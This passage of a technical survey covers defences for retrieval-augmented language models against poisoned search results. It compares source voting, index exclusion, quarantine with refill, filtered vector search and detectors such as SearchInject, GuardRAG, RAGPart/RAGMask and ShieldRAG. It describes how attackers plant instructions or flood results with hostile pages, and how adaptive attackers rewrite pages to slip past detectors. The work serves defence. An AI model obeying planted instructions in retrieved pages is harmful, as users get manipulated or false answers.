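Giving higher-ranked results more weight lets a model use many results without treating them all as equally reliable, but it also gives a hostile page more influence if it reaches the top. With Mistral 7B on RealtimeQA, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the hostile page ranked first and about 1% when it ranked fiftieth. RobustRAG, which ignores rank, did better against a hostile page in first place.

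### When counting sources fails

If hostile pages make up most of the results, these defences can make things worse. Suppose three of five documents are hostile and agree with one another, and the system detects every contradiction with the two honest ones. The largest consistent set is then the three hostile documents, so the system removes both honest ones, which a model without the defence could still have read. Such a majority was extremely unlikely in the example with independent pages, but an attacker who targets a poorly covered subject could produce one with a handful of pages.

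Often there are also fewer useful votes than search results. In the original data that Shen and colleagues used, an average of only 26% of the documents retrieved for a RealtimeQA question contained the correct answer word for word, compared with 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Ten results may therefore include only two or three that support the right answer, and two hostile pages that agree with each other could match them. The theorem's one-fifth limit counts only relevant documents, so it doesn't allow for even one hostile page when fewer than five documents are relevant.

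Zhang and colleagues found much the same when they checked the top five results for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. Reading more results helps a vote only if the extra results contain the answer, and it can lower accuracy for the reasons given earlier.

Sometimes only one source has the correct answer. If a phone company changes its prices this morning, its own announcement may be the only correct result among several old price lists. The old lists agree with one another and contradict the announcement, so a vote would discard the correct page even with no attacker involved. Preferring higher-ranked pages doesn't fix this, because ReliabilityRAG uses rank only to break ties between equally large sets of results.

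Honest sources may also split their votes among different answers. Suppose someone asks for the best lawn mower and gets ten results. Three hostile pages recommend one brand, while seven honest reviews recommend five others, with no more than two reviews choosing the same brand. If the system treats different recommendations as contradictions, the three hostile pages form the largest consistent set, even though they are only 30% of the results.

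A hostile page can avoid the vote by adding a claim that contradicts no other page. For example, it might give the same advice on weeds as the other pages, then recommend a harmful product that none of them mentions. The answers would be compatible, which would give ReliabilityRAG no basis for removing the page. RobustRAG's keyword version would probably filter out the product's name because it appears too rarely, but the same rule would also remove a useful detail that only one honest page gave.

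Counting publishers instead of pages would stop several pages on one website from counting as separate sources. It would be less effective against the paid promotion network described earlier, which used nearly 2,000 accounts. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether sources are independent and whether they all cite the same original claim, but they did not test this defence.

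## Why does excluding a page from the index help?

A hostile page may mislead the model, and it also takes the place of a good page that would otherwise have ranked high enough to be read. If a model reads k results and m of them are hostile, it reads only k − m good ones. Comparing sources can stop a hostile page from changing the answer, but the model still doesn't read the good page it displaced.

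Index exclusion prevents both for every question, because an excluded page can never take a place in the search results. Once all the hostile pages are excluded, the model reads k good pages, or every good page that matches the question if there are fewer than k.

The remaining pages also keep their order. With embedding search, removing a page doesn't change any other page's score. BM25 scores shift slightly, because they depend on how many documents contain each word, but in a large index one page makes almost no difference.

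### Three hostile pages in the top five

Take the question about weeds in a lawn again, with the same invented scores, and add three hostile pages that promote a harmful weedkiller.

| Rank | Page | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | University guide to lawn weeds | 0.84 |
| 2 | Hostile page A | 0.83 |
| 3 | Hostile page B | 0.82 |
| 4 | Magazine article on restoring a lawn | 0.81 |
| 5 | Hostile page C | 0.80 |
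| 6 | Comparison of herbicides | 0.79 |
| 7 | Advice on reseeding | 0.76 |
| 8 | Advice on mowing height | 0.74 |

The model reads five results of 4,000 tokens each. Suppose the operator can recognise all three hostile pages. It could respond in four ways.

| Response | Good pages read | Hostile pages read | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore the hostile pages | 2 | 3 | 20,000 |
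| Drop them without refill | 2 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Quarantine with refill | 5 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Index exclusion | 5 | 0 | 20,000 |

If the model is only told to ignore the pages, they still take up 12,000 tokens. Even if it ignores them completely, it has only two good pages to answer from. Dropping the pages saves those tokens and removes the risk of manipulation, but still leaves only two good pages. Refill gives the three empty places to the next pages in the ranking, which cover herbicides, reseeding and mowing.

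Quarantine with refill works as well as index exclusion for this one question, but not over many questions. Suppose page A reaches the top five for 200 differently worded questions, and a filter catches it 95% of the time. The model then reads the page about ten times. If the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it catches the page all 200 times is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 29,000.

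That calculation applies to filters whose result depends on the question. A filter that looks only at the page's text gives the same result every time, so it blocks the same pages as an exclusion rule based on the same check. With exclusion, though, the check happens only once, before anyone is waiting for an answer, so the operator can use a slower one, such as a review by a person. Mistakes also last longer, because a good page that the operator wrongly excludes is missing from every later answer.

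### When the candidate list runs out

Refill can only use pages that the search has already returned. For example, *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that checks up to 100 candidates, stops once it has accepted ten, and doesn't search again if it accepts fewer.

Now suppose the attacker has 97 pages about lawn weeds that all score between 0.77 and 0.90, with at least five above 0.84. Only three good pages score above 0.77, so the 100 candidates are those three and the 97 hostile pages, and the top five are all hostile.

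If the operator tells the model to ignore the hostile pages, the model still reads 20,000 tokens and has no good page to answer from. Dropping those pages without refill leaves the context empty. Quarantine with refill checks all 100 candidates but finds only three good pages (12,000 tokens), so two of the five places stay empty. Index exclusion keeps the 97 hostile pages out of the candidate list, so the search returns other good pages in their place and the model reads the best five.

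A longer candidate list would also solve the problem in this case, but it would take longer to filter, and an attacker with more pages could fill it too.

An attacker rarely needs anything like 97 pages to take most of the places. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, started with ten real web pages for each of 1,000 questions. They had GPT-5-nano combine these pages into new articles written to rank well, and added up to 20 articles per question. With BM25 choosing the top ten, the articles took this share of the places:

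| Articles added to ten real pages | Share of all pages | Share of top-ten places |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 43% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% |

With 20 articles added, the model read about two of the ten original pages on average. A language model that reranked the results favoured the new articles about as strongly.

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues added articles with false names and numbers. These took 14% to 24% of the places under BM25, and the model cited almost none of them. Accuracy still fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with 20 false articles per question. The model may have ignored the false articles but lacked the good pages they pushed out, or it may have used some false articles without citing them. The evidence for either explanation is weak, because accuracy also varied by about two points with the language-model reranker, which let in almost no false articles.

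### Removing hostile texts from a collection

The most direct test of removal is in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted five hostile texts per target question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and GPT-4o-mini answered from the top five results. When an attack succeeded, a tracing system called RAGOrigin used the question and the wrong answer to search for the texts responsible. The researchers then removed the texts it identified and asked the question again.

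Across five collections, the nine attacks succeeded 69% to 100% of the time before removal and at most 1% of the time afterwards. The researchers repeated the test with an older tracing system, RAGForensics, which missed many of the hostile texts in some attacks. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Before removal | After removal with RAGForensics | After removal with RAGOrigin |
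|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Jamming | 85% | 68% | 0% |
| Phantom | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| AgentPoison | 93% | 93% | 0% |

RAGForensics missed 80% of AgentPoison's texts, so on average it found about one of the five planted for each question. Removing that one made no difference to the attack. Exclusion works badly against an attacker who plants many texts unless it removes nearly all of them.

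For the same reason, removing only the texts that the model has read is often not enough. If an attacker has 40 copies that all outscore the good pages, and the model reads five results, deleting those five brings up the next five. Removing all 40 would take eight rounds, and users could get a wrong answer in each one. RAGOrigin therefore also examines texts ranked below the top five. It works down the ranking in groups of five, has the model answer from each group separately, and stops once half of the groups do not produce the wrong answer.

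RAGForensics, introduced in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), solves the problem by searching again. It permanently removes every text it classifies as hostile, then searches the rest of the collection, repeating this until it has found as many good texts as the model reads. On the attacks in that paper, it worked about equally well with 5 and with 40 hostile texts per question.

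Both systems need someone to report a wrong answer first, so at least one user has already been misled. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also measured success only on the questions the attackers had targeted. But a text removed from the collection can't cause wrong answers to other questions either.

### Filtering before or after a vector search

Many vector databases, which store and search embeddings, let an operator keep a page out of the results without deleting it by adding a condition to each search, such as "skip pages from this website". The result can match index exclusion or be as bad as dropping pages without refill, depending on when the database applies the condition.

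*Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) describes the main ways to keep barred items out of search results. With pre-filtering, the database finds the permitted items and then searches only those. With post-filtering, it searches everything and then removes the barred items from the results. With in-filtering, it checks whether items are permitted while it searches.

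Post-filtering can return too few results. pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, retrieves 40 candidates by default. If 10% of the items are permitted, four results remain on average, according to pgEdge's copy of the pgvector documentation. If the permitted items are scattered at random, about 63% of searches return fewer than five.

Since version 0.8.0, pgvector can refill its results without a fixed candidate list. It can keep searching until it has enough results or reaches a set limit, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* explains.

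Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* compares three filter settings. Pre-filtering, the default for newer indexes, returns k results whenever k permitted results exist. Post-filtering can miss some permitted results. A stricter version of post-filtering, which applies the filter only after choosing the overall top k, can return nothing.

Pre-filtering is slower than post-filtering, though usually not by much when the filter removes only a few pages. In Microsoft's tests on a million documents, it was about 30% slower when the filter allowed more than 30% of the documents, and about seven times slower when it allowed fewer than 2%.

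Barred items also make large databases harder to search, because these databases don't compare the question with every vector. A common method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the vectors closest to the question. If the search follows only links to permitted items, it may not reach some of the permitted items. If it goes through barred items too, it can reach them all but takes longer.

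*RACORN* (Kim and Choe, 2026) tested two approaches on three collections of 1 million to 100 million vectors, requesting 100 results each time. ACORN-1, which several search products have adopted in their own versions, follows only routes to permitted items, while ordinary HNSW also goes through barred ones.

| Share of items permitted | ACORN-1 searches that returned too few results | Median time with ordinary HNSW |
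|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3–1.1% | 30–65 ms |
| 1% | 2.4–10.5% | 77–139 ms |
| 0.5% | 12.8–48% | 146–227 ms |
| 0.1% | 100% | 590–755 ms |

Ordinary HNSW always returned the full 100 results. ACORN-1's lists could be poor even when full. With 1% of items permitted, it found only about 40% of the correct results. Kim and Choe's own method, RACORN-1, passes through a limited number of barred items but never returns them. It could find more than 95% of the correct results in their main tests and was usually faster than ordinary HNSW.

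These figures matter most to an operator that allows only a small set of approved pages. A list of barred pages normally leaves almost the whole index available, but it can still cause problems for a question that an attacker has targeted, because the barred pages are concentrated among the closest matches for that question.

Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, have a measure for this:

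$$\rho=\frac{r-1}{r+1},\qquad r=\frac{\text{share permitted near the question}}{\text{share permitted in the whole index}}$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means that permitted items are as common near the question as elsewhere, and −1 means that none are near it. Suppose an index of a million pages includes the 97 hostile lawn pages, which the operator has barred. More than 99.99% of the index is permitted, but only 3% of the 100 pages nearest the question are, so $r$ is about 0.03 and $\rho$ is about −0.94. Amanbayev and colleagues tested three widely used systems, FAISS, Milvus and pgvector, and all of them missed more of the right results when $\rho$ was below −0.3. An earlier paper, *ACORN* (2024), found that post-filtering fell furthest behind when the permitted items were far from the question.

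Excluding a page from the index helps partly because barred items can compete for places during the search. FAISS keeps a single queue of promising items, and barred ones take up room in it. Milvus keeps barred items in a separate queue, so they can guide the search without taking places from permitted ones. It also compares the question with every permitted item if the filter removes more than 93% of the collection, or if the normal search returns too few results. A short list of barred pages would never reach the 93% threshold, but the full comparison would still help when the normal search returned too few results.

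None of these studies tested a short list of barred pages clustered around one question, so it is unclear how often such a list would leave a real system with too few results. Deleting the pages from the index avoids the problem, because the search then has no barred pages to skip.

### When the replacement is no better

Exclusion improves an answer only if the page that moves up is better than the one removed. In Yu and colleagues' first experiment, the AI-written articles filled four-fifths of the places, yet accuracy hardly changed, probably because 67% of them contained the right answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. Excluding the AI-written articles would have given the model more varied sources but probably not more correct answers.

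The replacement may also be hostile. Suppose the lawn example has a fourth hostile page, D, with a score of 0.77. It starts in seventh place, so the model doesn't read it. If the operator removes A, B and C but misses D, D moves up to fourth. The model is still better off, with one hostile page instead of three, but it now reads a page that the original ranking had kept out. This can also happen with quarantine and refill.

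Some questions don't have five good pages. For the rare grass disease, only one legitimate page scored well, and some of the rest may be about other diseases. Amiraz and colleagues found that such near misses can lower accuracy. It may then be better to leave a place empty than to refill it, for example by setting a minimum score, though this wouldn't stop hostile pages, which often score well.

### When removing good pages lets hostile ones in

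Exclusion can increase the number of hostile pages that the model reads if it also removes good ones, because that lowers the competition level.

Suppose the lawn question now has three weaker hostile pages, with scores of 0.75, 0.73 and 0.72, and only the highest-scoring one reaches the top five. The operator adopts a rule that correctly excludes that page but also removes the university guide and the herbicide comparison, perhaps because both name many chemical products.

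| Place | Before exclusion | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | University guide, 0.84 | Magazine article, 0.81 |
| 2 | Magazine article, 0.81 | Advice on reseeding, 0.76 |
| 3 | Comparison of herbicides, 0.79 | Advice on mowing height, 0.74 |
| 4 | Advice on reseeding, 0.76 | **Hostile page, 0.73** |
| 5 | **Hostile page, 0.75** | **Hostile page, 0.72** |

The model used to read four good pages and one hostile one. It now reads three good pages and two hostile ones, and no longer sees the best page on the subject. The competition level has dropped from 0.74 to 0.71.

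A simple model gives a general condition. Suppose $G$ good pages and $H$ hostile ones compete for the places on equal terms. A rule removes a share $f$ of the good pages and a share $d$ of the hostile ones, without favouring high or low ranks. The hostile share of the places is then

$$\frac{H(1-d)}{H(1-d)+G(1-f)}$$

Excluding pages lowers the hostile share of the index only if the fraction of hostile pages removed, $d$, is greater than the fraction of good pages removed, $f$. A rule that removes 30% of the hostile pages and 1% of the good ones helps, even though it misses most of the hostile pages. If the same rule removed 40% of the good pages, the hostile share would rise.

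Good pages can also disappear because their publishers tell crawlers not to collect them, using a file called robots.txt. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60% of reputable news sites with such a file bar at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

Suppose 90 reputable pages and 10 misinformation pages compete for places, and a crawler loses 60% of the reputable pages and 9.1% of the misinformation pages. About 36 reputable pages and 9 misinformation pages remain, so the misinformation share doubles from 10% to 20%. This is an upper estimate, because a site that bars one AI crawler may admit others. The same study found that 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites actively blocked both Anthropic crawlers it tested. At those rates, the misinformation share would rise only to 10.8%.

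## How well can filters tell which pages to keep out?

Quarantine and exclusion only help if a person or program can recognise the hostile pages. A filter can let a hostile page through, or it can withhold a good one, which is called false quarantine. Avoiding either mistake alone is easy. For example, a filter that withholds nothing never loses a good page. Avoiding both requires a signal that hostile pages have and good pages lack, which is hard to find.

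Zhou and colleagues at Google and Harvard built SearchInject to catch search results with planted instructions. This filter, mentioned earlier, checks up to 100 candidates and stops once it has accepted ten.

### How SearchInject scores a page

SearchInject gives each candidate three numbers:

- Relevance, $r$, is the page's search score for the question, put on a common scale.
- Abuse, $a$, measures how much the page looks as if someone wrote it to rank for this question. It rises when the title contains many of the question's words, when the body repeats them, when the text overlaps with another document and when the page's code looks suspicious.
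- Instruction likelihood, $i$, measures how closely the wording resembles known planted instructions. It uses words, pairs of words and runs of three to five characters, which still match if an attacker changes the spacing or punctuation a little.

A standard statistical method, logistic regression, combines them into a risk score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\sigma(b+\beta_1 r+\beta_2 a+\beta_3 i+\beta_4\,ar+\beta_5\,ir),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

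The last two terms let abuse and instruction-like wording count for more, or less, when the page is also relevant. The weights $b$ and $\beta$ come from training on examples of hostile and clean pages. Zhou and colleagues didn't publish them, so the example below uses invented weights ($b=-4$, with $\beta$ weights of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 3, in order).

| Page | $r$ | $a$ | $i$ | Weighted sum | Risk score |
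|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile page, highly relevant | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5.07 | 0.994 |
| Hostile page, barely relevant | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.36 | 0.796 |
| Honest lawn guide that repeats the question's words | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.25 | 0.438 |

SearchInject withholds a page if its score is above 0.973853, so here it would withhold only the first. The researchers chose that threshold because, on 154 practice questions, it caught more hostile pages (about 80%) than any other threshold that withheld no more than 0.5% of the clean ones. A score of 0.97 doesn't mean that a page is 97% likely to be hostile, because the training gave hostile and clean pages equal total weight and the researchers never adjusted the scores to match real probabilities.

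### What it caught

The test collection was SciFact, which contains 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers and claims to check against them. Zhou and colleagues made four kinds of hostile page for each of 300 test claims. The table shows how often BM25 ranked each kind in the top ten.

| Kind of page | How it tries to rank | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title stuffing | repeats the claim's main words in the title and first sentence | 100% | 8.3% |
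| Doorway | opens with a summary written for the claim | 100% | 23.0% |
| Near duplicate | copies most of a relevant abstract | 76.3% | 19.7% |
| Hidden metadata | puts the claim's words in fields that readers don't see | 100% | 12.3% |

Across all four kinds, exposure fell from 94% to 16% with BM25, from 85% to 14% with latent semantic analysis (an older method of searching by meaning), and from 92% to 15% with a mix of the two. These are relative cuts of 83% to 84%. The 1,200 cases for each search method come from only 300 claims, so the researchers calculated a cautious margin of error. For BM25, the drop of 78 percentage points could be anywhere from 63 to 94.

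The filter barely harmed ordinary searches. Zhou and colleagues measured ranking quality with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are near the top. On a collection with no hostile pages, the filter lowered nDCG by at most 0.0018, from 0.6602 to 0.6584 with BM25.

The filter wrongly quarantined between 0.59% and 0.65% of clean placements, slightly above the 0.5% limit set on the practice questions. A placement is one page appearing for one question, so a page that appears for 50 questions counts 50 times. At a rate of 0.62%, a search with ten clean results would lose at least one of them about 6% of the time, and refill would replace whatever was lost. Zhou and colleagues point out that a low average can hide a publisher whose pages the filter repeatedly withholds.

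Whether a false-positive rate of 0.6% is low enough depends on how common hostile pages are. In the web crawl described earlier, Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one page in 124,000. A filter that caught 80% of such pages and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the rest would flag more than 900 good pages for each hostile page it caught. The same error rates look excellent for a question that an attacker has targeted. If three of ten results were hostile, the filter would remove an average of 2.4 hostile pages and 0.04 good ones.

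### Why one signal was not enough

Zhou and colleagues also tested filters that used only the abuse signal or only the instruction signal. The figures are averages over the three search methods. Exposure without a filter was 90%.

| Signal | Exposure | Change in nDCG on clean searches |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse only | 14.4% | −0.111 |
| Instructions only | 41.7% | −0.007 |
| Combined score | 14.9% | −0.001 |

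The abuse signal alone stopped as many hostile pages as the combined score, but it lowered ranking quality by nearly a quarter because good pages about a subject also use the question's words in their titles and repeat them in the text. The instruction signal lowered ranking quality less but missed many hostile pages, especially those whose instructions sound like ordinary prose. In the mixed search, even the combined score let through half of the pages with question-like requests about sentiment and 48% of those with conversational requests.

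The comparison isn't quite fair, because the filters had different false-quarantine rates. A stricter instruction filter might have caught more, and a more lenient abuse filter would have done less damage. The researchers also didn't test a combined score without the two multiplied terms, so it is unclear whether those terms help.

The relevance and abuse signals both depend on the question, which an operator doesn't have yet when deciding whether to index a page. Only the instruction signal works without a question, and using it alone left 42% exposure. SearchInject as tested is therefore a quarantine filter, but an operator could still use it to find pages to exclude from the index, for example by having a person review any page that it withholds for many different questions.

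### What the SearchInject test leaves open

The filter was trained on the same four kinds of page that it was tested on. The test instructions came from new categories, but the pages used the same tactics to rank as those in the training data. The filter could perform much worse on a fifth kind.

The test also left out the neural embedding models that current products use. A companion study by some of the same researchers, *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested a small neural model, BGE-small, after adding five pages that repeated the question. At least one of these pages reached the top ten for every question, on both SciFact and a medical collection. On SciFact, nDCG fell from 0.713 to 0.269. Hostile pages therefore get through this kind of search just as easily, but the researchers didn't run the SearchInject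 filter on it.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns how filtering affects what the model does with the pages. Zhou and colleagues took 104 cases in which the hostile page had reached the top five and gave the results to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The filter removed the hostile page in 83 of the cases. But even without the filter, they could not confirm that either model had followed a planted instruction in any case, though four cases per condition remained unclear. With no confirmed successes to reduce, the experiment shows that the filter reduced exposure to hostile pages, but not whether it reduced successful attacks.

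### Looking for the words that make a page rank

To make an off-topic page appear for a question, an attacker has to add something that links the page to the question. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to weaken that link in embedding search, neither of which involves recognising instructions.

RAGPart splits every document into five fragments and embeds each one. It then averages the vectors of three fragments at a time, which gives ten combinations, and runs one search for each. It selects the documents that appear in the most result lists. Suppose an off-topic page has four fragments that score 0.2 for the lawn question and one, with the planted words, that scores 0.9. A combination that includes the planted fragment scores $(0.9+0.2+0.2)/3\approx 0.43$, well below the competition level of 0.74 in the earlier example.

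After a normal search, RAGMask takes each candidate page, hides a few words at a time, and measures how far the page's similarity to the question drops. If hiding the words causes a large drop, it deletes them. It then ranks the shortened pages again.

The researchers tested both methods with four embedding models on Natural Questions and on FiQA, the financial collection. The attacks ranged from adding the question into the page to having a language model rewrite the page to match it. Without a defence, a hostile document appeared in the results for 10% to 95% of questions, depending on the attack and the embedding model. RAGPart with three-fragment combinations reduced this to between 0% and 14%, and RAGMask to between 0% and 9%.

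The defences also made searches miss good documents. On Natural Questions, the searches found at least one right document for 74% of questions on average without a defence, 49% with RAGPart and 61% with RAGMask. The drop with RAGPart is about a third, which is a large loss, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe it as minimal. The cause is probably the same arithmetic that stops the attack, since a long, legitimate page with one good paragraph on dandelions also has one high-scoring fragment and four low ones.

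RAGMask lets the operator choose how large a drop in similarity triggers a deletion. The next table shows the effect of that choice on FiQA, against pages rewritten by a language model.

| Drop that triggers deletion | Questions with a right document | Questions with a hostile document |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 66% | 7% |

The middle setting looks best, since it removes more than two-thirds of the exposure and loses almost no correct documents. The strictest setting is worth considering only where a hostile page does much more harm than a missing answer.

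RAGPart does most of its extra work in advance, but the index must hold ten vectors per document instead of one. RAGMask does its work while the user waits. With passages of 200 tokens and ten tokens hidden at a time, it embeds each passage 20 more times, which makes 400 extra embeddings for 20 candidates. Embedding models are small compared with the model that writes the answer, so this may take less computation than having that model read each page separately.

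Neither method can stop a false page that ranks well without added words, such as one that gives Berlin as the capital of France. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that only a defence at the answering stage can deal with such pages.

### Looking for groups of similar pages

A single false page on the right subject may look normal, but five pages that an attacker wrote for the same question tend to resemble each other. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GuardRAG* that hostile passages were closer to one another than to the honest ones in 896 of 900 cases.

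GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, drops near-copies and groups the rest by similarity. To decide how close passages must be to form a group, it measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour and finds the largest gap in those distances. One test question was what title football's statistics federation gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five hostile passages gave the title as "World's Best Defender", though he was a goalkeeper. Each was within 0.37 of its nearest neighbour, while the other five were at least 0.61 from theirs. GuardRAG set the limit halfway between, at about 0.49, so the hostile passages formed a group.

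Each group of three or more then gets a suspicion score:

$$S=\cos(q,\mu)\cdot\log(n+1)\cdot\frac{1}{d}$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the group, $n$ the number of passages in it and $d$ their average distance from the centre. The score is highest for a large, tight group that closely matches the question, and GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score. ReliabilityRAG does the reverse and keeps the largest set of sources that agree.

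When five of the ten passages were hostile, removing the group worked far better than ReliabilityRAG. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 8% of questions from HotpotQA, 0% from Natural Questions and 2% from MS MARCO, compared with 46%, 37% and 40% under ReliabilityRAG, whose guarantee doesn't cover that many hostile passages. Across three attacks, GuardRAG removed 87% to 100% of the hostile passages and up to 10% of the honest ones.

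Retrieving more passages before filtering also improved accuracy. In a test with three hostile passages and Llama 2 13B, filtering the top five passages lowered the attack's success rate from 76% to 8%, but only 60% of the answers were correct because few passages remained. Filtering the top ten instead raised the share of correct answers to 86%.

GuardRAG can also remove honest passages, because honest sources agree with one another too. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a collection with no attack, GuardRAG removed 36% of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Even without the paraphrases, it removed 11%. For a question about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, five hostile passages and four honest ones all described the town's location, so GuardRAG grouped them together. It removed all nine and left an apartment listing. The model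 still gave the right county, presumably from memory.

The detector in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It identifies the words in each result that most influenced the model's answer, and raises an alarm if the same words recur across results. In a balanced setting, it caught about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms for 13% of clean searches. For 17 questions where at least three honest passages directly supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. That sample is small, but one would expect more false alarms when honest passages support the same answer.

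GuardRAG also relies on finding a group of similar pages, so a single hostile page, such as those in the CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG attacks, normally stays in the context. If three honest pages resemble each other closely enough, GuardRAG may remove them and leave the hostile one. It is therefore a poor defense against a single carefully written page, though it is suited to cases where an attacker floods the results.

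GuardRAG took 7.7 seconds per question on two consumer graphics cards, compared with 11.3 for ReliabilityRAG and 12.0 for RobustRAG. The answering model's input and output totaled about 408 tokens, roughly a fifth of ReliabilityRAG's total, because GuardRAG's grouping doesn't require calls to that model.

### Searching again for evidence

An attacker can also mix pages written in different ways, so that they don't form one tight group. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, designed a defence for such mixtures. It has a filter, but the filter is only the first step:

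1. ShieldRAG retrieves five documents and gives each a BM25 score against the question. It drops those with very low scores, which share too few words with the question, and those with very high scores, which may be stuffed with its words.
2. The model answers the question from each remaining document separately.
3. The model rewrites the question around each of these answers, and ShieldRAG searches again, leaving out the documents it has already used.
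4. The model picks out the well-supported claims from the new documents, writes down what it knows about the subject from training, and answers from both.

Wei and colleagues tested it with three models and three ways of writing hostile documents. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the attacks succeeded on 0% to 2% of questions, compared with 8% to 95% for an ordinary system. The harder test mixed the three kinds of hostile document and added five per question to the collection. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, and the last column shows how the model did without search.

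| Questions | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, ShieldRAG | Correct, ordinary | Correct, ShieldRAG | Correct, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 88% | 14% | 10% | 57% | 56% |
| Natural Questions | 64% | 5% | 30% | 77% | 81% |
| MS MARCO | 66% | 10% | 36% | 80% | 82% |

ShieldRAG prevented most of the damage, but under this attack the model did only about as well as it would have without searching. The questions are old and well known, so the model can often answer them from memory, and ShieldRAG explicitly prompts it to do so. Memory would not help with a question about this morning's phone prices.

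Removing ShieldRAG's filter raised attack success on Natural Questions from 5% to 12%. With the filter, a hostile document still appeared in the second search for 58% of questions. ShieldRAG therefore works much more by making the model harder to mislead than by keeping hostile documents away from it.

It also calls the model nine times per question on average and takes 4.6 to 4.9 times as long as an ordinary system. On the same machines, RobustRAG took 3.4 times as long.

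### What happens when attackers adapt

All the main results above come from attackers who didn't try to get around the filter. Security researchers consider that a weak test, because a real attacker can study a defence and change tactics. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much difference changing tactics can make. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. For most of these defences, the reported attack success rate had been near zero.

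The researchers attacked each defence by trying a text, seeing how close it came to working, and using the result to improve it. Programs did most of this automatically, and more than 500 people joined a competition to do it by hand. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Four of the defences were detectors that flag suspicious text, which makes them the most similar to the filters in this section. Automated attacks beat three of these detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have flagged a lot of harmless text.

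Nasr and colleagues didn't test SearchInject or the other filters described here, and some of their conditions favour the attacker more than web search does. Their programs received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, whereas someone trying to get a web page past a search engine has to publish it, wait for a crawler and then guess why it didn't appear. However, an attacker who can run a copy of the filter avoids this delay, and these filters are simple enough to copy at least roughly from their published descriptions.

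A search filter has one advantage over a detector that only looks for instructions. The features that make a hostile page suspicious may also help it rank, so an attacker who removes them could make the page rank lower. Experiments by Sung and colleagues suggest that this advantage is small. The researchers tried a rule that rejects any page containing at least 95% of the question's words, with rarer words counting for more. It stopped every page that repeated the whole question, the attack it was made for. But on long SciFact claims, hostile pages that used only four random words from the claim, about 40% of its useful words, still reached the top ten for 90% of claims in a mixed search. A lower threshold would catch more of these pages, but it can also remove many good ones, since relevant pages naturally contain the question's words.

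Two of the teams tested attackers who knew about their filter. Jiao and colleagues first split the five hostile passages into two differently worded sets. This hardly helped the attacker, whose success rate was 6%. They then let the attacker write 15 passages and use GuardRAG's own responses to choose the five that were hardest to group. Success rose to 23%, compared with 77% without a defence. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker ShieldRAG's score limits and up to ten rewrites per question. On HotpotQA, success rose from 20% to 27%, and the share of hostile documents that passed the first filter rose from about one in five to nearly half.

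These numbers are encouraging, but both attackers had small budgets. Nasr and colleagues argue that a convincing test should not artificially limit the attacker's effort, so 23% and 27% are better read as minimums. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who can see the final answers and learn from them.

The other filters have had less testing of this kind. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that beating RAGPart would take a fragment with an unusually long vector, which is hard to produce and easy to spot, but they didn't test this with an actual attack. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers could exploit SearchInject's rule and that fixed tests can overstate protection. They recommend further checks on what the model does with the pages that get through.

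Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, and most planted instructions found on the open web so far are unsophisticated. But a persistent attacker can keep submitting new versions. SearchInject left a 16% rate of getting past the filter with BM25. If each version independently had that chance, at least one of ten would get through 83% of the time. Excluding the whole site after the first hostile page would make each further attempt harder, because the attacker would need another site to publish on.

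## How do working products restrict what can be retrieved?

Many controls in working products use simpler tests than a filter, which has to judge each page by its text. These tests include whether the operator has a stored copy of the page, which site it is on, and who may read it. Search operators set some of these rules, and developers, organisations and publishers set others.

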